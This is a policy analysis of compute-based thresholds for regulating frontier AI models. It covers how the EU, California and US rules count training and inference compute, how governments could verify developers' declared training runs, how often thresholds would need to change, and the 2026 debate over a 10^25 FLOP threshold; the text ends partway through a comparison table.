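This figure leaves out the extra computation that long texts require. It is about a millionth of the compute Meta used to train the model. At 40% utilisation, it would take about 28 H100 chip-hours, or $56 at $2 an hour. Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real cost would be higher, but many individuals could still afford it.

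A developer can foresee that a larger token budget will help and can plot performance against budget for its existing models, but that curve will probably be too low for the next model. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. As the price per token falls, ordinary users can afford budgets that only a laboratory could afford at release, with no change to the model.

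### Which later computation the laws count

| Rule | The developer's own work after pretraining | Another company's changes | Use of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the guidelines read it | Counted, including private synthetic data | The company becomes a new provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute | Not counted |
| SB 53 | Counted: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | No separate cutoff | Not counted |
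| Proposed US rule of 2024 | Included in "training", but unclear whether to add separate runs together | No separate cutoff | Not counted |

*Beyond Training* examined the EU's Act, the 2023 US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference. It argues that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference through repeated attempts or longer reasoning. These figures are illustrative, but there is some evidence for savings of that size in coding. Davidson and colleagues found that AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and filters them, could match a model trained with 100 times the compute by producing 1,000 times as many candidates.

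The boundary between training and inference is less clear than it appears in the table. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, which takes the same kind of computation as answering a user, but this counts as training because the results change the model's parameters. The EU's guidelines also count the operations one model uses to write training data for another. The total excludes only computation that does not lead to a change in any model.

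Counting compute beyond pretraining also prevents an obvious way to avoid a threshold. Kaplan notes that developers facing a cap on pretraining could move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. If the law counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler preferred in 2024, this would lower a model's legal total without changing the computation performed. It would not lower the total under the EU's or California's rules.

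Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem, because the sum would mostly measure how popular a model was. A popular chatbot may use more computation answering customers in a few months than its developer used to train it, while one criminal with a dangerous model uses very little. The amount of computation allowed for a single task matters more, and users often set it after release.

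### When a later change requires a new notice

The EU's rules depend on who makes the change and whether the model has already crossed 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, sends no notice, and decides six months later to use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total will be 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. If it had planned the extra work from the start, it should have included that compute in its original estimate and given notice then.

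The guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. A provider that has notified the Commission of a model trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore double that total through reinforcement learning, apparently without sending another notice. The improvement might be as large as that from GPT-4o to o3.

For another company modifying the same model, the cutoff would be a third of the original training compute, or about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. None of the techniques in the table of compute-equivalent gains comes close to that share; the most compute-intensive used about 10%. The post-training of DeepSeek-R1, at about 20% of the total, would also have stayed below the cutoff if an outside company had done it. The one-third rule therefore applies to companies that do something close to training a new model, but not to those that make only the low-compute changes Davidson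 and colleagues found so effective.

Under California's SB 53, a developer crosses the computing threshold if it adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a model trained with 8 × 10^25. The law requires the developer to publish a report when it releases the model, and another for a substantially modified version, but doesn't require notice of the additional training. Under the proposed US rule, a developer would clearly have had to include a later round of reinforcement learning in its next quarterly filing only if that round used more than 10^26 operations by itself.

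No law requires a new notice when somebody writes better software for an existing model or raises its token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but the Commission's officials or scientific panel would have to notice the change first. Providers of models above the threshold must keep assessing the risks while the model is in use, so their tests may reveal the improvement, but Article 52 does not require them to notify the Commission again.

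## Can a government check a developer's declared plans?

A government can check whether a developer has enough chips for the training run it has declared. It is much harder to check whether the developer intends to carry out that run or a larger one, because most of the evidence of its intentions is inside the company. Evidence that outsiders can examine appears gradually, first as chips and buildings, then as records of use, and after the run as logs, accounts and testimony from staff.

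### Honest error and concealment

Suppose a developer gives no notice of a training run in March because, it says, it plans to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the legal threshold is 10^26. The run finishes in July at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The engineers may have kept training because the loss was still falling, management may have decided in May to add more reinforcement learning, or the first estimate may have been too low. The developer may also have planned the larger run all along. The final total is the same in each case, so even a perfect measurement of it would not show whether the developer had hidden its real plan.

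An investigator would have to find out what the developer knew in March. Budgets, chip reservations and forecasts from small test runs are usually dated, and the European Commission expects providers to document the assumptions and method behind their estimates and how uncertain they are. These records protect an honest developer whose forecast turned out wrong. But records from March can't show a decision made in May, so a rule can deal with late decisions only by requiring the developer to keep its estimate up to date, as the EU guidelines do.

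Sometimes the declared and measured figures differ only because of the counting rules. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The EU guidelines let providers leave out these repeated calculations, so the declaration could be correct even though the gap is larger than the Commission's 30% margin of error. An inspector would need to know how the training software worked before treating the gap as suspicious.

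### Before the run: chips, buildings and power

Authorities can follow advanced chips from the factory because so few factories make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the 2026 study that found no independent checks in existing laws, reports that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. A registry could give every chip an identifier and record its owners until it is scrapped. Software could also confirm roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The study cites an estimate that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

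A purchase record shows the most training the owner's chips could do, but the owner is often not the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. About half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shared the rest with internal uses such as recommending content. An official could not tell from Google's purchases alone how many chips were available for its next large model.

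Buildings are harder to overlook. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate a site's power and computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Cooling equipment is especially useful because it is outdoors and the number and size of its fans indicate how much heat the chips produce. But TechSpot reports that capacity estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn.

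Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska data centre has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, it could perform about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is enough for one very large training run or six runs just above 10^26 operations, but the estimate does not show which of these Google plans, or whether it will use the site only to serve customers. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user and marks the entry "speculative".

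Electricity gives a second estimate of capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year give a broadly similar figure. Both methods cover the whole company, so neither shows the size of any one training run. A meter at a single site can show a long period of heavy use, but a climate simulation may look much the same as a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published measurement of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

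### During the run: records of use

To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how many hours and with what network connections. These records are the best support for Heim and Koessler's view that outsiders can verify compute. Under one proposal, the cloud company would count each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold.

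On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach half that amount in about two weeks, so an alert at that point would come about two weeks before the run crossed the threshold.

Converting chip-hours into operations also requires knowing the chips' utilisation and the numerical precision used. Suppose a customer has used 50 million H100 chip-hours. At 20% utilisation and ordinary precision, the total is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 60% utilisation and a lower precision that doubles the chips' speed, it is 2.2 × 10^26. The same number of chip-hours could therefore reflect a run well below the American thresholds or one at more than twice that level.

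Vladimir_Nesov's revised estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, in the discussion begun by backslashN, shows how much numerical precision matters. Nesov first assumed 8-bit arithmetic but now thinks 16-bit is more likely. The new estimate has about a quarter of the operations but half the hardware, 25,000 H100 chips instead of 50,000, because a chip works more slowly at the higher precision. Nesov also changed the assumed model size and data per parameter, and Anthropic has published none of these figures.

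Software can also help identify what a cluster is doing. Classifiers that use signals such as power draw and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but only under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to mislead the authority. A larger gap is that cloud companies have no records of runs in a developer's own data centres.

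### After the run: logs, accounts and staff

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector must confirm both that a developer's declared uses of computing power are genuine and that there were no others.

A developer can save copies of the model's weights at intervals during a declared training run and record the data used in between. An inspector then repeats a few segments of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. A match is good evidence that the developer trained the model as described, but it does not rule out a second model that the developer never mentioned.

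To rule out a second model, the inspector has to account for everything the chips did, a method called compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not exceeded a threshold, by verifying all its workloads and showing that together they used up the data centre's whole capacity. In practice the capacity is uncertain. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips over 90 days, for which the developer has accounted for 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP:

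| Assumed average utilisation | Operations the cluster could have performed | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

The first assumption leaves no room for an undeclared run above 10^26, while the second leaves room for one twice that size. The right assumption depends on what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Sensors such as power meters could narrow the range, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with this approach too.

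Employees are the remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, and both have precedents. How well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are to the company. Interviewers can look for inconsistencies between several engineers' accounts. Before a training run begins, staff can also describe what management intends, which meters cannot record. For checking a plan, a protected channel for employees may therefore be more useful than a very accurate count of operations afterwards.

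Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about agreements between rival states, where a government might help to hide a violation. A domestic authority has an easier task because it can usually demand documents and punish false statements, and the company cannot count on the government to help hide a violation.

### What is ready and what is unproven

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. The ones most relevant to a declared training run are these:

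| Mechanism | What it could show or do | Rating in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Chip-hours and hardware used by each customer | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Approximate activity of a whole site | Deployable now for coarse detection |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present | Deployable now |
| Chip registry and software location checks | Who owns the chips and where they are | Near term |
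| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Number of operations performed | Needs research and development |
| Training records that an inspector can replay | Whether a declared model was trained as described | Needs research and development |
| Approval keys held by several parties | Prevent a run until all have agreed | Speculative |

Existing mechanisms can show roughly how much hardware a company used, but those that would measure training compute directly are still unproven. The H100 chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them, so they offer weak protection against a dishonest owner. The study cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into sufficient use. Even if work had begun when the study appeared in April 2026, such counters would not be widespread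 before late 2031.

Secure areas on chips could eventually prove what program a developer had run without exposing its code. At the time of the study, those on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and chip companies may have made more progress in private. The study concludes that existing mechanisms are enough for reporting rules like the EU's. That is reasonable for detecting large discrepancies, such as a developer that declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses enough chip-hours for 10^27. It is too optimistic for runs near a threshold, where uncertainty about utilisation alone can make it unclear whether the law applies.

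### Why laws rely on the developer's own figures

Legislators have had little choice but to rely on developers' own figures, because nobody outside the company has a better one at the time of notice. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that laboratories usually keep their training compute secret because of competition, and that publishing even a general statement about Claude put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). To measure compute itself, an authority would need access to data centres or training records. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever controls the verification process.

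The result resembles tax filing, in which the company calculates its own figure and the authority can audit it and punish a false one. It can work without the authority checking every return, but only if companies expect some audits. The European Commission has had the power to demand information and fine providers since August 2026, so it could run such audits. California cannot audit a declaration of planned compute because SB 53 does not require one.

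### Clusters as an early signal

Clusters are visible much earlier than training runs. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that many of the largest data centres should reach full capacity within about two years. A developer may settle the details of a training run only days before it starts. Once a cluster is built and has its own power supply, it is also hard for the developer to change it or deny that it exists.

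A cluster's future use is much less certain. xAI built Colossus 1 and used it for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole site, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. After that deal, an official who had watched Colossus 1 since 2024 would have needed to ask Anthropic, rather than xAI, what would be trained there next. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* adds that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google.

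A bigger cluster does not necessarily mean a bigger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, even though companies kept building data centres. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the three developers that Epoch AI compared, final training runs took a small share of spending on compute for research and development. The rest went to other work, such as experiments.

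The limit that a cluster's size places on a training run is useful mainly for checking the very largest runs. A developer needs about 32,000 H100 chips to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, enough for about 500 such runs at once. A run of 3 × 10^27 operations in the same time would need nearly a million H100s. Only the very largest data centres have that many, so officials could use a list of clusters to find where a run of that size might take place.

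The 2023 executive order would have required owners to report a cluster's location and computing power, but not who was using it. If owners had also had to name their main tenants and report any changes, officials would have known which developers to ask about their plans, though they would still have depended on the developers' answers. Training runs spread over many sites would be harder to see, but *The Closing Window* notes that most of the world's AI computing power is, for now, in relatively few large data centres.

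## Where should the threshold sit, and how often must it move?

A compute threshold has to fall by a factor of about six each year to keep covering a particular capability, at the central estimate of algorithmic progress. To cover only the largest models, it has to rise four- or fivefold a year, because leading developers keep enlarging their training runs. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would be 2.8 × 10^24 if it tracked a capability and 2.5 × 10^27, or 900 times as high, if it tracked the largest models at fivefold a year.

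A fixed threshold therefore errs in two directions. It misses capable models that were trained efficiently, as the 10^26 threshold apparently missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. It also covers more and more ordinary models, because an amount of compute that only a few companies could afford in 2023 soon becomes routine. Both errors can occur at once, because some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. A mediocre model from an inefficient developer can be above the threshold while a better model from an efficient one is below it.

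### How many models pass a fixed threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They first estimated that the total computing power companies use for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of figures from two sources, 6.3-fold and 3.4-fold, with the lower given three times the weight. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years, with the rest going to serving users and running experiments.

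The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and most of the rest went into models 10 to 100 times smaller. Kumar and Manning assumed this pattern would roughly continue. They drew models at random from each size range until the compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median totals, with 90% ranges in brackets.

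| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

These totals are cumulative. An authority that receives notices would care more about the number of new models each year. Based on the medians, about 32 new models would exceed 10^25 in 2026 and 48 would in 2028, or nearly one a week.

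The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell within the simulation's 90% ranges, but this was a fairly easy test because Kumar and Manning had fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023. The data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, it cost over $1 million to train or has over a million monthly users. The list covers the largest models well and smaller ones badly. By 2028, models at 10^25 will be far behind the leaders, so the forecast for that threshold will probably be too low. But some of the models counted will be available only in China, outside the reach of European and American rules.

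A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the size of the largest training run, which depends on how much the developer spends on the cluster, how much computing power a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI found that spending had grown about threefold a year, and expected performance per dollar to improve only 1.3-fold a year and the length of runs to grow about 1.13-fold. Most of the growth in large models therefore comes from companies spending more, and only a small part from cheaper computation.

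In Epoch AI's median scenario, there are about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if it booms. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model, so a law that treats each version separately would cover more models.

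The two forecasts give similar counts of models above 10^26 for the end of 2026, 24 and 30. But they use the same list of models, and outsiders estimated many of the training compute figures on it. The December 2026 disclosures suggest that such estimates have been too high for Anthropic and may be too high for other secretive developers. If so, fewer models have passed 10^26 than the forecasts imply.

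The number of models above 10^25 FLOP should change much less, because a model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of an estimated 2 × 10^26 still exceeds the lower threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, so at least some of them must fall between the two thresholds.

The disclosures also raise a question about both forecasts, which assume that compute will keep growing as it has. Epoch AI left out algorithmic progress because it found little evidence of how progress affects investment. If developers can stay at the frontier with smaller runs, they may spend more of their compute on research and serving customers, and the number of very large models will grow more slowly. But one company's figures are not enough to correct an industry-wide forecast. Until authorities can see other developers' records, the 10^26 column is best read as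 an upper estimate for closed models and the 10^25 column as a rough guide.

### Allowing for legal delay

A legislator who wants a threshold to keep covering a capability has to set it below what the capability needs today, because the number must last until the next one takes effect:

starting threshold = compute needed today ÷ g^T

Here g is the yearly improvement in efficiency and T is the number of years the threshold has to last. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, efficiency improves sixfold a year and the law takes two years to update:

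10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The threshold would have to start near 3 × 10^24. On the assumptions behind Clark's estimate, a run of that size costs about $2 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. If updating the law took only six months, the threshold could start at 4.1 × 10^25, and the smallest run it covered would cost about $28 million. When updates are slow, legislators must therefore choose between covering many small developers from the start and missing the capability before the next update.

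T includes the time between reviews and the time a review takes to become law. If reviews happen every year and each takes another year to become law, the evidence behind a threshold is two years old when the threshold is replaced. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it halves about every four and a half months.

The result depends heavily on g. If efficiency improves ninefold a year, the central rate for the most efficient models, the starting threshold is 1.2 × 10^24. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it is 1.3 × 10^25, about ten times higher. Careful drafting cannot resolve this uncertainty, and a threshold based on the central estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

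Post-training gains do not require a further reduction. Ho and colleagues measured capability by the benchmark scores of finished models such as GPT-5, so their sixfold rate should already include whatever reinforcement learning and fine-tuning added before release. Dividing by those gains separately would count them twice. The rate excludes most of what users add later, such as better software or token budgets far above those in the original tests, and a cautious legislator could leave a separate margin for these. The slower rate, a halving about every eight months, comes from research on pretraining, so anyone who relies on it needs to allow for post-training.

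The threshold does not have to keep falling for every capability that comes to need less computing power. Once officials understand a capability and have prepared defences, they learn little from notice of the fiftieth model that has it. Lowering the threshold matters most for capabilities with no good defence, because the fiftieth developer could be careless.

### Who can change the number

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. After consulting experts from the member states, the Commission adopts a delegated act, a measure made under a power given to it by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can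 extend this period by another three. Kumar and Manning note that the threshold can move up or down.

In California, any change the Department of Technology recommends needs the Legislature's approval. If legislators act on the department's first report by passing an ordinary bill in 2027, the change takes effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after public comments closed. An urgent bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

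The US Commerce Department lost its power to update the federal thresholds when the 2023 executive order was revoked. Its Bureau of Industry and Security could also adjust the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that used 10^26 FLOP to identify the models it controlled, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. The department therefore has no pre-training notice threshold to update, though a new law could give it one.

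The table shows how much the compute needed for a capability would fall during each procedure, assuming a sixfold drop each year. The times are illustrative. The European one is six months for preparation plus three for objections, and the federal one is roughly how long the Commerce Department worked on its quarterly reporting rule without finishing it.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time from evidence to new threshold | Fall in compute needed |
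|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 9 months | 4-fold |
| US federal rule | Secretary of Commerce | 15 months or more | 9-fold or more |
| California statute | Legislature and governor | 19 months | 17-fold |

A federal rule that changed only the number would probably take less time than one that created a reporting system. California's timeline is less flexible because it depends on the legislative calendar, and the new threshold would have to last at least until January 2029, when another bill could take effect. The Legislature would have to set the threshold at about 10^24 FLOP to still cover, at that date, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in June 2026.

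The Commission has been able to change its threshold quickly since the Act entered into force in August 2024, but it has not done so, despite pressure to raise the threshold. In the US, the pressure is to lower the 10^26 threshold because it covers too few models. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to keep updating their thresholds as technology and the market changed, but a regulator cannot tell which way to move a threshold until it decides whether the threshold should track a capability or the leading developers.

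### Thresholds tied to the largest model

A threshold can also move automatically. Kumar and Manning describe "frontier-connected" thresholds, which depend on the largest model trained so far. For example, a regulator could look up the largest model every three months and apply its rules to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the next three months would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

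A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps growing. A narrower band, within a factor of about three, would cover 6 to 8 models a year.

However, the steadiness follows largely from their method. They assumed that compute would be spread among models in much the same proportions every year, so the number near the top could not change much. The actual numbers varied more, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI projects 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2030 if the past trend continues, but only 3 if one or two developers pull ahead and 56 if investment spreads widely.

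A more serious weakness of a relative threshold is that it rises while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a model trained with that much compute can help someone build a biological weapon. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold will be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP two years later. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, a developer could by then build an equally dangerous model with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 900 times less than the threshold. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier.

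One developer's decision to do a larger training run could also exempt its rivals. If Anthropic's next pretraining run were as large as Nesov guesses, about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to a tenth of that, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. New models trained with about as much compute as most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would then fall below the threshold.

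A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would also be hard to plan for, because developers start planning up to a year before a run and could not be sure which threshold would apply when training began. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret, and publishing the threshold would reveal it, since anyone could multiply the threshold by ten. A legislator could put a ceiling on the threshold to stop it from rising too far, but once the largest runs had pushed it to the ceiling, the threshold would be fixed again.

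### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In the United States, the dispute in 2026 was about whether to lower the threshold to 10^25 for large companies. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended the lower number since June. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposes to cover any developer that meets both of these conditions:

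- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP of training
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

A government agency would review these conditions at least once a year. Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework and regular risk reports, engage an independent evaluator and protect their models against theft. The proposal does not include notice before training, but a law could use the same conditions to decide who must give it.

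Anthropic has become more generous to growing companies. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave a revenue cutoff of about $100 million as an example.

McCandlish argues that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. That would weaken the suspicion that Anthropic chose the number to burden its rivals, but Anthropic admits it cannot see their training data. McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That can be only part of the explanation, because SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident would have been an obstacle whatever the model's size.

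Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress in the autumn, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a federal threshold would largely replace the 10^26-operation threshold in California and New York.

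Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill for making dangerous models too hard to stop and for setting no standards for evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who called the draft a translation of the June framework into legislative language.

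David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would cover too many companies. In an October post, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that well-funded laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small developers, so the rules might protect the companies they were meant to restrain.

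This is a good objection to a threshold based on compute alone. On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and a start-up can raise that much before it has a product. The comparison with 10^27 is weaker. Four days after Sacks made it, Anthropic disclosed that some frontier models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a large gap in compute between a model and the largest runs can correspond to a much smaller gap in ability.

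The revenue test addresses most of the remaining concerns, provided the final bill keeps it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. The spending test covers companies that SB 53 treats as small because they sell almost nothing, even though they have raised billions. A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research can afford to comply.

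Sacks's word "eventually" matters because the $500 million cutoff rises only with inflation, while AI revenue is growing much faster, so more companies will pass it each year. Many software companies could soon earn $500 million from products that use AI, and some of them fine-tune large open models. If the law added a model's original training compute to the compute used to modify it, a company that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have "developed" a model above 10^25. Congress could prevent this by counting only the developer's own computation, or by adopting something like the EU's one-third rule for modified models. Under either rule, Sacks's "most of Silicon Valley" would be a considerable exaggeration.

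The revenue test has its own drawback, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will cost less than $7 million in computation in about 15 months, even if chips get no cheaper. A small company could then build it and have no duties under Anthropic's proposal, even if its training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

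An exemption for small companies makes sense for expensive duties, such as independent evaluations and protection against skilled thieves, but a notice before training costs very little. Even the far more demanding quarterly filings that BIS proposed would have cost each company only about $67,000 a year. Legislators could therefore require notice from every developer planning a model above 10^25 and reserve the expensive duties for large companies. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 40 new models above that threshold in 2027. An office the size of the EU's could easily read three or four short notices a month, but it would find it hard to evaluate 40 models in a year.

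## What could replace or supplement training compute as an early trigger?

Nobody has found a trigger that is known before training, accounts for improvements in algorithms, and is easy for an outsider to check. The main weakness of planned training compute is that it does not account for better algorithms. A company's spending and the forecast loss of its next model can partly make up for this, but spending does not show when a training run will start, and forecast loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

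### The case against compute

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base rules on. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) puts her case to policymakers. Cohere accepts that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, where the measured quantity is closely tied to the harm. Low birth weight, for example, directly signals danger to a baby. A compute threshold for AI depends on two weaker links, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

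Cohere points to capability gains from cleaner data, fine-tuning and new architectures rather than more compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Falcon 180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Comparing parameters overstates the difference in training compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text (about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon). By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 8B about 7.2 × 10^23. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, which is still a large difference for models released seven months apart, though smaller than the 22-fold difference in parameters.

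How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on what data it learned from, where people use it and how much safety work its developer has done. Cohere warned that developers would game a compute threshold, and that officials would focus on large harmless models and overlook present harms from smaller ones. It also complained that probably no existing model met the thresholds. That was a fair description of the 10^26 threshold in 2024, but Grok 4 has since been trained with about five times that much compute.

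*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, replied to the critics. It conceded that compute is a crude proxy but argued that the alternatives are worse. Officials can count a model's users or judge its impact only after release, and the money spent on a model tracks its performance less closely than compute does. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would catch some dangerous models that a threshold misses, but it would require thousands of evaluations of harmless models, many of them built by start-ups that could not afford the tests.

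The argument about timing still holds, because users, impact and test results are unknown when a developer plans a run. The argument that compute correlates with capability is now weaker. Transformer wrote that leading language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute", but GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 and took less compute to train. Some of the 2026 Claude models are exceptions too. Transformer also suggested raising the threshold if the next generation of models proved harmless, which would have excluded even more of these efficient models.

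Hooker was therefore largely right that the link is unstable, but an authority that wants early notice still needs a measure it can apply to a plan. The table compares the candidates.

| Measure | Known before training? | Captures better algorithms? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Yes | No | Roughly, from hardware records |
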